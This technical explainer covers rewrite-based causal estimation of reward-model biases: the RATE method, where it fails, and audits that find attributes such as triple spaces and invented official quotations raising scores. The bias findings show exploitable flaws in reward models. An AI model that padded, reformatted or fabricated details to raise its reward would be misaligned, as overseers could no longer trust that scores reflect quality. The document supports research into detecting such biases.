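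They found a milder bias when they didn't add errors. They estimated the effect of a review's length on a program that classifies sentiment, using sets of reviews in which long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew. The drift could happen if, for example, rewriting made positive reviews sound slightly more positive and negative ones slightly more negative.

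### Checking the rewrites

Reading a sample of the rewrites is the obvious way to check them. Reber and colleagues treat this as part of writing the instruction, which they revised after seeing how GPT-4o followed it. They say reading works well for confirming that the target attribute changed but less well for noticing other changes. A reader looking for a change in sentiment may miss a corrected comma, and can't tell by reading how much the correction affects the reward model's score.

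Automatic rules can check every rewrite. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that act as judges, tells the rewriter to shorten a review while keeping every fact, number, name and claim. It then accepts only rewrites that meet limits on length and on word overlap with the original. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, discards rewrites that are empty, identical to the original or too different from it in wording. For some kinds of text, it also requires the numbers to stay the same.

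Such rules catch gross failures, but a rewrite that changed "able" to "unable" would pass all of them. If stricter rules mostly reject rewrites of long or complicated responses, the estimate describes only the responses that are easy to rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also narrows the estimate, by checking whether an attribute applies to a response before rewriting it and leaving out the responses where it doesn't. Analysts usually want this narrower average, since there is no sensible effect to estimate for the excluded responses.

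Analysts can also measure other attributes before and after rewriting. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses a language model to score original and rewritten transcripts for confidence, sentiment and the strength of the company's guidance, and to flag invented figures. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier for each aspect of a restaurant review and used the classifiers to filter out rewrites that changed the wrong aspect. These checks find only the side effects that someone thought to list, so relying on them loses part of rewriting's advantage over regression. An analyst who adjusts for length because the rewrites are longer also faces the problems described earlier, that a control may be badly measured and that adjusting for it may remove part of the effect.

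A more general approach is to ask a language model whether anything else changed. In *RewardExplainer*, two models score, from 1 to 10, how well rewrites of 50 response pairs make the intended change and preserve the rest. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites. A model that tidies text without being asked may not count tidying as a fault when judging.

*Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether an edit to a model's prompt, such as changing a patient's gender, has a larger effect than a harmless rewording. An analyst of reward models could apply the same check to scores by asking the rewriter to reword each response without changing the target attribute. If rewording alone raises scores by 0.4 points, a 0.3-point effect of sentiment is not convincing. The comparison is imperfect because asking for a rewording may not have the same side effects as asking for a more positive text.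 For example, a rewriter is unlikely to reverse a fact when it only has to find different words.

Using several rewriters helps show whether a result depends on which model did the rewriting. If their estimates differ, at least one rewriter has side effects that the others lack, or they interpret the attribute differently. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share a side effect, such as correcting spelling. Averaging several rewrites from the same model helps less, because it evens out random differences in wording but not changes the model makes every time. When Gat and colleagues averaged over ten rewrites of each review instead of using one, the error of ChatGPT prompted without examples fell only from 0.32 to 0.29.

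### Separating length from content

Some researchers use rewrites to train reward models, where unintended changes can teach the model to reward the wrong attribute. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model improve or worsen one quality of an answer, such as its clarity. They acknowledge that they can't produce perfect counterfactual texts and that length may change along with clarity, so they also show the reward model the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the model should learn not to reward the difference in length by itself.

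In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to control length and content separately. They divide responses into five groups by length, from very short to very long, and treat responses in the same group as equally long. They count two responses as having the same content if both convey the same meaning, even if the tone, structure or amount of repetition differs.

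GPT-4o-mini then makes two kinds of edit:

- To change length with content fixed, it adds or removes filler, repeats or prunes redundant sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format.
- To change content with length fixed, it removes or elaborates details, substitutes different information, or replaces figurative expressions with literal ones.

The first kind of edit is like padding the short basil answer with filler, and the second is like changing its advice without adding words.

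Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 474,000 edits with content fixed and 471,000 with length fixed. A program can check length by counting tokens, but to check content they trained a classifier to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. The checks removed only about 1 per cent of the length-fixed edits and even fewer of the content-fixed ones. Either GPT-4o-mini rarely failed or the checks were lenient, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

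The researchers used the content-fixed edits to look for length bias in a reward model. Suppose the model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. They shorten A to B's length, or lengthen B, and see whether the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons for a pair, they classify the original preference as length-biased. They classified 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47 per cent) this way.

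The researchers had selected pairs in which the longer response won, so this figure doesn't mean that length decides almost half of all preferences. Some of the reversals may also have causes other than length. Paraphrasing and changes of format alter more than the number of words, so a reward model that gives higher scores to responses with bullet points could reverse its preference when an edit removes them. And if A leads B by only 0.1 points, any edit that lowers A's score by 0.2 will reverse the order.

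Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated, and they suggest extending it to tone and coherence. One could get a baseline for the 47 per cent by paraphrasing each response without changing its length and counting how often the preference still reverses.

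## Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

The single-rewrite estimate compares a text that the rewriter has polished with one that it hasn't. Reber and colleagues remove this imbalance by asking the rewriter to switch the attribute back. They then compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's. They call the method RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators.

The researchers thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis for suggesting second rewrites, originally to check whether the first ones were perfect counterfactuals. If they were, switching an attribute and switching it back would restore the original score.

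### The algorithm

For a response y to a prompt x, let Re(y, 1) be the rewriter's version with the target attribute and Re(y, 0) its version without. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Label the responses and ask the rewriter to switch the attribute in each, as for the single-rewrite estimate. This gives the first rewrite.
2. Give the rewriter the first rewrite, without the original, and ask it to switch the attribute back. This gives the second rewrite.
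3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

If the original has the attribute, so does the second rewrite, and the difference is

d = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

If the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite has it:

d = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging d gives estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE in the same way as before.

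The original still matters although its score drops out, because it supplies the topic and content of both rewrites.

The procedure also works for a judge that compares two responses directly. The analyst shows the judge both rewrites and uses its preference instead of the difference between two scores.

### Two film reviews

The table shows two reviews from the experiment in which Reber and colleagues misspelled reviews that began with a vowel.

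| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The second rewrite of the misspelled review began with a vowel again but kept the first rewrite's corrected spelling, so the two rewrites scored the same. Averaged over the two reviews, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.05. A raw comparison of the originals would give −2.4.

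The same pattern appears in ten excerpts that the researchers drew at random and scored with ArmoRM, a reward model. The originals scored between 0.05 and 0.10. For the three excerpts with added typing errors, the single-rewrite difference averages −0.021 and the double-rewrite difference averages 0.0001.

The rewriter doesn't have to correct every error. In one review printed in full, GPT-4o fixed the opening sentence and left the rest unchanged, including "aMny ealry reviewers". The original scored 0.052 and both rewrites scored 0.062. The remaining errors appear in both rewrites, so they cancel too.

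### Why the side effects cancel

To prove that RATE works, Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into three parts. W is the target attribute. Z is everything that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the topic and the language, since a rewriter asked to make an English review more positive will keep it in English. The third part, ξ, is everything that rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling and sentence structure.

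One assumption is that the side effects do not depend on the input text or on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. The rewriter draws a new ξ from the same distribution for each rewrite. If the rewriter is GPT-4o, for example, both rewrites should have the spelling and sentence structure typical of GPT-4o.

The other assumption is that the contribution of ξ to the score is additive:

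R(x, response) = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ)

Here A is the part of the score that depends on the target attribute and the stable properties, and B is the part that depends on the accidental properties. The attribute's effect can therefore vary by topic, but correct spelling must add the same number of points to a positive review as to a negative one.

Take an original that has the attribute, with stable properties z and accidental properties v. The first rewrite lacks the attribute and the second has it. Let m be the average of B over the rewriter's distribution. Then

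Expected score of the first rewrite = A(x, 0, z) + m

Expected score of the second rewrite = A(x, 1, z) + m

When the analyst subtracts, m disappears:

Expected difference = A(x, 1, z) − A(x, 0, z)

The true effect compares two versions of the response that both keep the original's accidental properties v:

[A(x, 1, z) + B(x, v)] − [A(x, 0, z) + B(x, v)] = A(x, 1, z) − A(x, 0, z)

The two results are the same, so the estimate is right on average. The proof for originals without the attribute differs only in the order of the rewrites. If scores are bounded and the responses are an independent sample, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

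The subtraction works whenever side effects contribute the same amount, on average, to both rewrites of a response, even if they are large or harmful. This condition is weaker than the one the researchers assume. The half-corrected review meets it but breaks the stated assumption, because its remaining typing errors come from the original and not from GPT-4o.

Let a₁ be the average contribution of side effects to rewrites with the attribute and a₀ the average contribution to rewrites without it. If the true effect is t and the scores are additive, then

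RATE = t + a₁ − a₀

The estimate is therefore wrong by exactly the difference between the two contributions.

### Tests against known or expected answers

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in three experiments where they knew or could predict something about the right answer. The first was the typing-error experiment described above.

The second tested how length affects a sentiment classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT. The researchers assumed the true effect was close to zero, because an accurate classifier shouldn't call a review positive for being long. They sorted film reviews by length and sentiment and sampled eleven datasets, each with equal numbers of long and short reviews and of positive and negative ones. The datasets ranged from one in which half of the positive reviews were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative review was short.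 The researchers give the sample size as 9,374, though the counts in their appendix add up to 9,148.

The third experiment used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer to estimate the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. The researchers varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity across datasets, from no correlation to a perfect one, where every complex response was helpful and every simple one unhelpful. They didn't know the true effect, but they expected it to be positive and to stay the same across datasets.

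| Experiment | Expected effect | Raw comparison | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vowel, with typing errors | About zero | Falls as errors increase | Falls as errors increase | Stays near zero |
| Length, with sentiment | About zero | Rises steeply with the correlation | Near zero, drifts downwards | Stays near zero |
| Helpfulness, with complexity | Positive and constant | Rises with the correlation | Nearly constant | Nearly constant, slightly more stable |

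These results are strong evidence against the raw comparison. In the most extreme datasets, overlap fails completely, so regression could not have separated length from sentiment or helpfulness from complexity either. Rewriting still works because it creates the missing combinations, such as short positive reviews.

The main evidence for a second rewrite is the experiment with typing errors, since the single-rewrite estimate did almost as well in the other two experiments. The typing-error experiment was designed to produce the kind of side effect that RATE removes, a correction that the rewriter makes once and doesn't undo.

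A stable estimate can still be wrong. If GPT-4o made responses more complex whenever it made them more helpful, and ArmoRM rewarded complexity, the estimate would be too high by the same amount in all eleven HelpSteer datasets. Reber and colleagues argue that RATE's stability shows that the rewrites don't change the second attribute. The sentiment experiment supports this claim because its estimate was both stable and close to the expected value of zero. The HelpSteer experiment has no known value to compare with, so it can't rule out a constant error.

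### A failure that the round-trip check misses

The direction of a rewrite matters when the rewriter makes another change while adding the attribute and undoes that change while removing the attribute. The following invented example is not from the RATE paper.

Suppose a reward model ignores length and rewards detail. The rewriter adds detail worth 0.8 points when asked to lengthen an answer, and removes the same amount when asked to shorten one.

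| Original | Score of original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Long answer | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

RATE estimates an effect of 0.8 for length, although the true effect is zero. The extra detail appears in every rewrite with the attribute and in none without it, so its effect doesn't cancel and a₁ − a₀ is 0.8.

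The round-trip check compares the scores of the original and the second rewrite. Both have the same value of the target attribute, so a gap between their scores means that something else changed. The check doesn't catch the problem in this example, because the two scores are equal.

The check can't detect such errors because it only measures the disagreement between the two estimates. For an original with the attribute,

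Single-rewrite difference − double-rewrite difference = R(original) − R(second rewrite)

If the original lacks the attribute, the sign reverses. The check passes when rewriting once and rewriting twice give the same result, and here both give 0.8.

Something similar happened with the text about the criminal justice degree, which GPT-4o described falsely when it made the text more negative. When GPT-4o made the text positive again, the score rose from 0.039 to 0.109, close to the original's 0.107. RATE attributes the whole difference of 0.070 to sentiment, although only the negative version contains a false statement.

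An original text and its second rewrite can also differ in content even when their scores nearly match. One reviewer called the story of the film *Such a Long Journey* a "jumble of subplots". After two rewrites, the review praised "a masterful blend of narratives" and recommended the film highly. The original scored 0.1127 and the second rewrite scored 0.1131.

A failed check is more informative, although side effects may not be the cause. An assistant's neutral description of bouillabaisse scored 0.100, and the analysts, using two-way labels, had labeled it negative. GPT-4o rewrote it as praise, which scored 0.102, and then rewrote the praise to call the soup "a disappointing example", which scored 0.051. The single-rewrite difference is 0.002 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.052. They differ mostly because the original was neutral, so the single rewrite compared praise with a neutral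 text instead of a negative one.

### Information that the second rewrite can't restore

The rewriter can also fail to restore the attribute. A user in the HelpSteer data asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the assistant listed five with their chart positions. Asked to make this less helpful, GPT-4o wrote, "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When it then had to make that sentence more helpful, it added a friendly opening and said that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but it didn't name any.

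The three versions scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the single-rewrite difference is 0.043 and the double-rewrite difference is only 0.009. The smaller difference is misleading because it comes from comparing two useless rewrites, one politer than the other.

GPT-4o could not recover the list because in the second step it received neither the original response nor the user's question. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the question could cause problems for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

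The loss also occurs in other responses. The researchers print excerpts from seven more helpful HelpSteer responses with their scores. Across these seven, the single-rewrite difference averages 0.038 and the double-rewrite difference averages −0.0002. In three of them, the second rewrite scored lower than the unhelpful version it was supposed to improve. Seven responses are too few to estimate an effect, but they show that rewriting twice can introduce an error that rewriting once avoids.

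Removing an attribute may be harder than adding one. When *RewardExplainer* simply asked a language model to make each change, one judge gave the rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 8.0 for removing one, and a second judge gave 9.4 and 8.4. The scores combine success in making the change with preservation of the rest of the response, so the lower scores for removal could mean more side effects or more failed removals.

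### Is the added detail part of the attribute?

A defender of RATE could reply that the detail in the invented example is part of the length attribute rather than a side effect. The instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute, as Reber and colleagues say, and lengthening an answer normally means saying more. On this view, 0.8 is the correct effect of length as the rewriter interprets it.

This is a reasonable defence if the analyst wants the total effect of asking for a longer answer, although another model given the same instruction might add more detail or less. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the reward model would score padded answers higher. The defence also fits badly with the instruction to "change *nothing* else".

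If every change that depends on direction counts as part of the attribute, the assumption that side effects don't depend on direction becomes true by definition. RATE then always correctly estimates the effect of everything that differs systematically between the rewriter's versions with the attribute and its versions without it, but nobody can say what that includes until they have examined the rewrites.

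Analysts can find out what that includes. In the invented example, they could find the added detail by counting the facts in each pair of rewrites. They could also repeat the analysis with an instruction to lengthen each answer without adding information. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to zero, they would know that the reward model was responding to the detail.

### Is the second pass like the first?

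RATE compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. Reber and colleagues describe both as being in "rewrite space", where GPT-4o's habits affect them equally. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) uses a similar idea to detect machine-written text. It treats rewriting as a projection that moves a human text into the region of texts a model would write. An exact projection would leave a text already in that region unchanged.

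Real rewriters only come close to this. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, measured how much models changed texts on a scale where 0 means no change. The distance was 0.602 when they rewrote human texts and 0.348 when they rewrote their own. RATE needs the smaller distance for machine-written texts, because its assumption concerns where the texts end up and not how far they move. But 0.348 is still a large change, and rewriting made the models' own texts 11 per cent shorter. Those texts were not rewrites of human ones, so the comparison with RATE's second pass is only approximate.

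Suppose that the second pass adds further polish worth s points. When the original has the attribute, the version with the attribute gets the extra polish, so the estimated ATT is t + s. When the original lacks it, the version without the attribute gets the polish, and the estimated ATU is t − s. If a share p of the originals has the attribute, the overall estimate is

t + s(2p − 1)

If the true effect is 0.3, the second rewrite adds a further gain of 0.1, and 80 per cent of originals have the attribute, RATE gives 0.36. In the earlier example with the same true effect and share, a gain of 0.4 from the first rewrite reduced the single-rewrite estimate to 0.06. RATE is usually the better choice if most of the tidying happens in the first rewrite, but it can still create a false difference between the ATT and the ATU.

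In one example, an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching contained a link with a placeholder in place of the address. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when it lengthened the answer and dropped it when it shortened the answer again. The original scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the reshortened version 0.138. The estimated effect of length is an increase of 0.013 if the longer version is compared with the original, but a decrease of 0.011 if it is compared with the reshortened version. Part of the second estimate may be due to the missing placeholder.

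### When the score is not additive

If the accidental properties change how much the target attribute matters, RATE measures the attribute's effect on text that the rewriter has cleaned up. For example, a reward model might give little credit for a positive tone in a misspelled response and more in a clean one.

| Text | Negative version | Positive version | Effect of positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
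| With typing errors | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Without typing errors | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If all the originals contain typing errors, the true average effect in the dataset is 0.1. The rewriter corrects the errors in both rewrites, so RATE gives 0.5. In symbols, with everything else unchanged,

Effect on the originals = E[R(x, 1, z, v) − R(x, 0, z, v)]

RATE = E[R(x, 1, z, ξ̃) − R(x, 0, z, ξ̃)]

where v stands for the original's accidental properties and ξ̃ for the rewriter's.

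Both figures are causal effects, but they apply to different texts. A developer who uses the reward model to train an assistant may prefer RATE's figure, since the assistant's responses are probably more like GPT-4o's rewrites than like comments written by people. Someone who wants to explain the scores in the original dataset needs the other figure.

Additivity is especially doubtful when the score is a probability, such as the output of a sentiment classifier. If an improvement adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. A property's effect therefore depends on how high the score already is. For reward models, analysts can easily test the assumption by adding the same typing errors to both rewrites of each response and checking whether the difference in scores stays the same.

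### Rewriting in parallel

Instead of rewriting the rewrite, an analyst can ask for two separate rewrites of the original, one with the attribute and one without it, and compare them:

d = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

This takes as many rewrites as RATE, two for each original. Both texts go through the rewriter only once, so neither gets extra polish from a second pass. Both also come directly from the original, so the rewriter could keep all five titles when asked for a helpful version of the answer about songs.

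*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to study systems that answer questions from documents. To measure how much having the answer in a document helps, the researchers mask the answer in one copy and a random passage of the same length in another. The mask itself may confuse the system, but it appears in both copies, so its effect cancels. Differences between the masked passages don't cancel. An answer is often a name or a date, and hiding one may damage a sentence more than hiding ordinary words.

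Parallel rewriting has its own weakness, because one of the two instructions asks for an attribute that the original already has. If a misspelled review already begins with a vowel, a rewriter asked to make it begin with one might return it unchanged. The typing errors would then remain in only one version, which would bring back the bias of the single-rewrite estimate. The rewriter might also overdo the attribute, for example by making a long answer even longer.

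To avoid this, the analyst can ask for a rewording that leaves the attribute unchanged. The two edits should be of similar size, since a rewriter that changes only a few words will correct fewer errors. *Compared to What?* asks for paraphrases that change nearly the same share of the text as the edit under study. Swapping a patient's gender changed a model's answers to 14.9 per cent of medical questions, but paraphrasing changed 14.1 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

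*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) applies the same principle inside a reward model. To reduce the model's dependence on attributes such as length and confidence, it has to identify how each attribute appears in the model's internal representation of a response. It compares rewrites that change an attribute with matched control rewrites, and uses a separate training term to capture the changes that all the rewrites share. Otherwise, the effect of rewriting in general on the model could be mistaken for the effect of length.

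| Side effect | Rewriting twice | Rewriting in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter corrects typing errors | Cancels | Cancels if the rewriter edits both versions equally |
| A second pass adds further polish | Remains | Does not arise |
| The first rewrite loses information | The second rewrite lacks it too | The other version can keep it |
| The rewriter leaves a text alone if it already has the attribute | Does not arise | Brings back the single-rewrite bias |
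| Lengthening adds detail and shortening removes it | Remains | Remains |

The last row uses the invented example again. The rewriter turns a short original worth 2.0 points into a long version worth 2.8 and a short version worth 2.0, so parallel rewriting also gives a difference of 0.8.

Parallel rewrites may also be noisier. In RATE, the second rewrite is made from the first, so if the first drops a joke, the joke is missing from both. Two independent rewrites can each drop something different, which makes the difference measured for any single response less reliable but doesn't bias the average if both versions lose equally valuable material.

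Analysts can use both designs with only three rewrites per original, because the designs share the rewrite that switches the attribute. If the two estimates differ, the version with the original's attribute value scores differently when the rewriter makes it directly than when it makes it from the opposite version. Comparing the estimates would probably reveal the missing titles in the answer about songs, but not the added detail in the invented example, where both designs give 0.8.

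## What interventions have shown about reward models

Researchers have used rewritten responses to measure how attributes affect working reward models, search for unwanted preferences, and test explanations of individual choices. The results often contradict comparisons of unedited responses, but they depend on the rewriting model and the prompts.

### Where raw comparisons and rewrites disagree

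Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several open reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The texts were film reviews, HelpSteer responses and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers expressed each effect in standard deviations because reward models use different scales.

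Raw comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Confounding could explain both results. Long, complex or helpful responses may also be better in other ways. The effect of sentiment would look too small if the positive responses were worse in some other way, for example because people explain complaints more carefully than praise.

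RATE may also have overestimated the effect of sentiment, because GPT-4o sometimes made a response negative by making it false, as it did with the description of the criminal justice degree.

### A reward model retrained to reduce bias

The disagreement matters most when developers want to know whether they have fixed a bias. NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, retrained a reward model called FsfairX on data described in *OffsetBias* (2024) to try to reduce several biases, including a preference for long responses. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8 to 89.8 per cent, and accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 65.1 to 80.7 per cent. On a separate test for biases, the total score improved but several category scores fell.

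A raw comparison suggests that NCSOFT's model depends much less on length than FsfairX does. The improvement is smaller under RATE, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the retraining may have inadvertently penalised complexity.

These two findings may be connected. Suppose that long responses are complex 60 percentage points more often than short ones, and that nothing else differs between them. The raw difference in score between long and short responses is then

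Raw difference = effect of length + 0.6 × effect of complexity

If length adds 0.1 points and complexity adds 0.5, the raw difference is 0.40. Suppose retraining leaves the effect of length unchanged but makes complexity lower the score by 0.1 points. The raw difference falls to 0.04 because the model is now biased against complex answers. A developer who relied on the raw difference would wrongly conclude that the length bias had almost gone.

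This is only one possible explanation, because Reber and colleagues measured length and complexity on different texts. But it shows why a developer should not judge a fix by the raw comparison that revealed the problem.

### Is length bias an artefact?

Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of raw comparisons. They printed eight randomly drawn ELI5 answers with scores from ArmoRM, which help to show how strong the evidence is. Four of the original answers count as long and four as short. The table gives the average score of the long versions minus that of the short versions.

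| Original answers | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

With one rewrite, length seems to matter a good deal, because the originals' scores only range from 0.079 to 0.140. With two rewrites, the effect almost disappears. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but the difference between the two results is worth explaining because it can't come from rewrites tidying the answers and raising every score equally. Half of the originals are long, so equal gains would cancel in the single-rewrite average.

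The difference may arise because the short originals were untidier and gained more from GPT-4o's corrections. If so, RATE correctly removes the difference. The four include the informal answer about video games, in which GPT-4o standardised the capital letters.

The other explanation is that the second rewrite didn't fully reverse the first. For example, GPT-4o lengthened a short answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives by explaining each advantage. When it then shortened the text, it kept some of the added explanations, such as why small drives suit compact devices. The shortened version scored 0.163, against 0.134 for the original. Rewriting can also remove information, such as the song titles in the answer about hit songs. If the two rewrites differ less in content than real long and short answers do, RATE's estimate of the effect will be smaller.

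GPT-4o's long and short versions may also differ less in length than the originals do. Suppose that every 100 extra words add 0.1 points to the reward. If the long originals are 200 words longer than the short ones, but GPT-4o's long versions are only 50 words longer than its short versions, the correct estimates would be 0.2 for the originals and 0.05 for the rewrites, even though each extra word would add the same amount in both cases.

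All the rewrites came from one version of GPT-4o, so "longer" meant whatever that model produced when instructed to lengthen a text. The instruction was to change nothing else, but it did not specify whether to add filler or information. The confidence intervals are narrow because the experiments used many texts, and they do not include uncertainty from the choice of rewriter.

Some later work still finds or assumes a preference for length. *RewardExplainer* reports that RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, tends to reward text that repeats the same content at greater length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to remove five biases, including one toward length, and cites earlier research for the claim that reward models often favour long responses regardless of how helpful they are.

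Raw comparisons probably overstated the effect of length in the models that Reber and colleagues tested, possibly by a lot, but RATE's results don't support a claim about length bias in general. To show that most of the effect is an artefact, someone would have to repeat the test with other rewriters, report how many words and facts each pair differs by, and test padding separately from added content.

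### Searching for biases nobody listed

With RATE, an analyst must choose an attribute in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated this choice in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led RewardBench 2 and, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), still ranked first in March 2026.

Wang and colleagues define a bias as an attribute that the reward model favours and people would not want. To avoid the cost of asking people, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. An attribute A counts as a bias if

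R(A) = average of [R(x, response with A) − R(x, response without A)] > 0

J(A) = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the response with A < 0.5

The search worked as follows:

1. For each of 20 topics, such as requests for political opinions or questions about invented events, language models wrote user prompts and six open models answered them.
2. A language model received several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggested attributes that were more common in the high-scoring answers.
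3. GPT-5-mini added each suggested attribute to existing answers. The researchers kept the attributes that did most to raise the reward model's score and lower the judge's opinion, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the test.
4. The final candidates went through further tests on new prompts, with rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The suggestions thus come from correlations, as in a dataset audit, but an attribute survives only if adding it changes the score.

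This search tests about 320 attributes for each topic, so some would pass by chance. Wang and colleagues found 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, and retested them on held-out data. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. To pass, an attribute needed a statistically significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters, so a single rewriter's side effects could not produce a finding.

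### Triple spaces

The candidate attribute that most surprised the researchers was putting three spaces between words. It came from the search on prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on political events and figures. The table shows the attributes that led to it, measured on small batches during the search.

| Attribute | Change in reward model's score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
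| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction only because one of the sampled answers contained a typing error. The original suggestion, that errors raise the score, was wrong because they lowered it. But a variation of a variation on that suggestion did raise the score.

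An audit of existing responses could not have found that triple spaces raise the score, because none of the sampled answers had them. The causal interpretation is also unusually clear, because the rewrites that Wang and colleagues print differ from the originals only in spacing. Nobody knows why the spacing raises the score. It does not do so for every topic, but it did for most conversational prompts that called for plain text.

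### When an attribute stands in for a broader one

Most of the other candidates are harder to isolate. For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model favoured answers with a short quotation from a named official or agency. One user asked whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had secretly let people on different platforms play together. The original answer said this could not be verified, and the rewrite added an invented statement by the game's developer that nothing had changed.

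The reward model might favour quotations, official sources, definite answers or invented details in general. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a broader attribute by hand, which was whether the answer includes specific but false details about the event. Adding them raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 16 per cent of the time. For this test, they told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused the request, which makes it less likely that the reward model was simply rewarding compliance.

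They warn that an attribute found by the search may be a special case of a broader bias, or only correlated with the attribute that matters. They advise reading the altered pairs before relying on a description.

Many of the sampled answers were short refusals, which almost any addition makes much longer. When a user asked how to sneak into a concert, the original answer was "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite added a sentence about the mistakes that get people caught, which lengthened the answer from 5 words to 29, although the instructions asked for a similar length. The reward model might have given a higher score after the addition of any relevant sentence. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would test this.

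### How good were the pairs?

Wang and colleagues checked the rewrites in four ways:

- GPT-5-mini judged whether each rewrite had the attribute. For 16 of the 17 candidates, at least 91 per cent did.
- The three rewriters' effects on individual answers were clearly correlated.
- GPT-5-mini scored how well each rewrite preserved everything else, and gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10.
- A language model saw an original and its rewrite, without the description, and guessed what had changed. Its guess usually matched.

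The guessing test is valuable because the model isn't told what to look for, though it may still miss small changes. In two of the other checks, GPT-5-mini judged its own rewrites.

The exception in the first check was a candidate about using long paragraphs instead of short lines when suggesting ideas for TikTok videos. This attribute was present in 77 per cent of the rewrites but also in 30 per cent of the originals, so only about half of the pairs differed in it. If the other pairs' scores stayed the same, the average change in score would understate the attribute's effect by about half.

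The definition of bias requires two rewrites of each answer, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original as the version without the attribute, since most originals lacked it. Their result is therefore a single-rewrite estimate and has the weaknesses described earlier, although they told the rewriters not to correct mistakes.

### Another definition of bias

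In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a definition that needs no rewriting. For each prompt, it takes the answers that a language model would normally write and subtracts the average score of those without the attribute from the average score of those with it:

R(A) = average over prompts of [E(score | A present) − E(score | A absent)]

They call this natural but hard to calculate, because some attributes rarely occur in ordinary answers. The definition also measures something different, a raw comparison within each prompt. Differences between prompts can't distort it, but answers with the attribute may still differ from the others in many other ways.

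Sometimes a developer needs to know which attributes correlate with high scores. Suppose a developer has a model write 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Any attribute that correlates with high scores will become more common, whether or not it causes them. Adding triple spaces raises the score, but they would not become more common if none of the 16 answers contained them. Wang and colleagues make the related point that, during training, an assistant may never learn a bias that requires text very unlike what it normally writes.

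### Explaining individual choices

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, which an average effect can't do. They look for changes that would reverse the preference, starting with 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in the two responses, then makes the preferred response worse in that respect or the rejected response better. If the preference reverses, they treat the attribute as strongly relevant to the choice.

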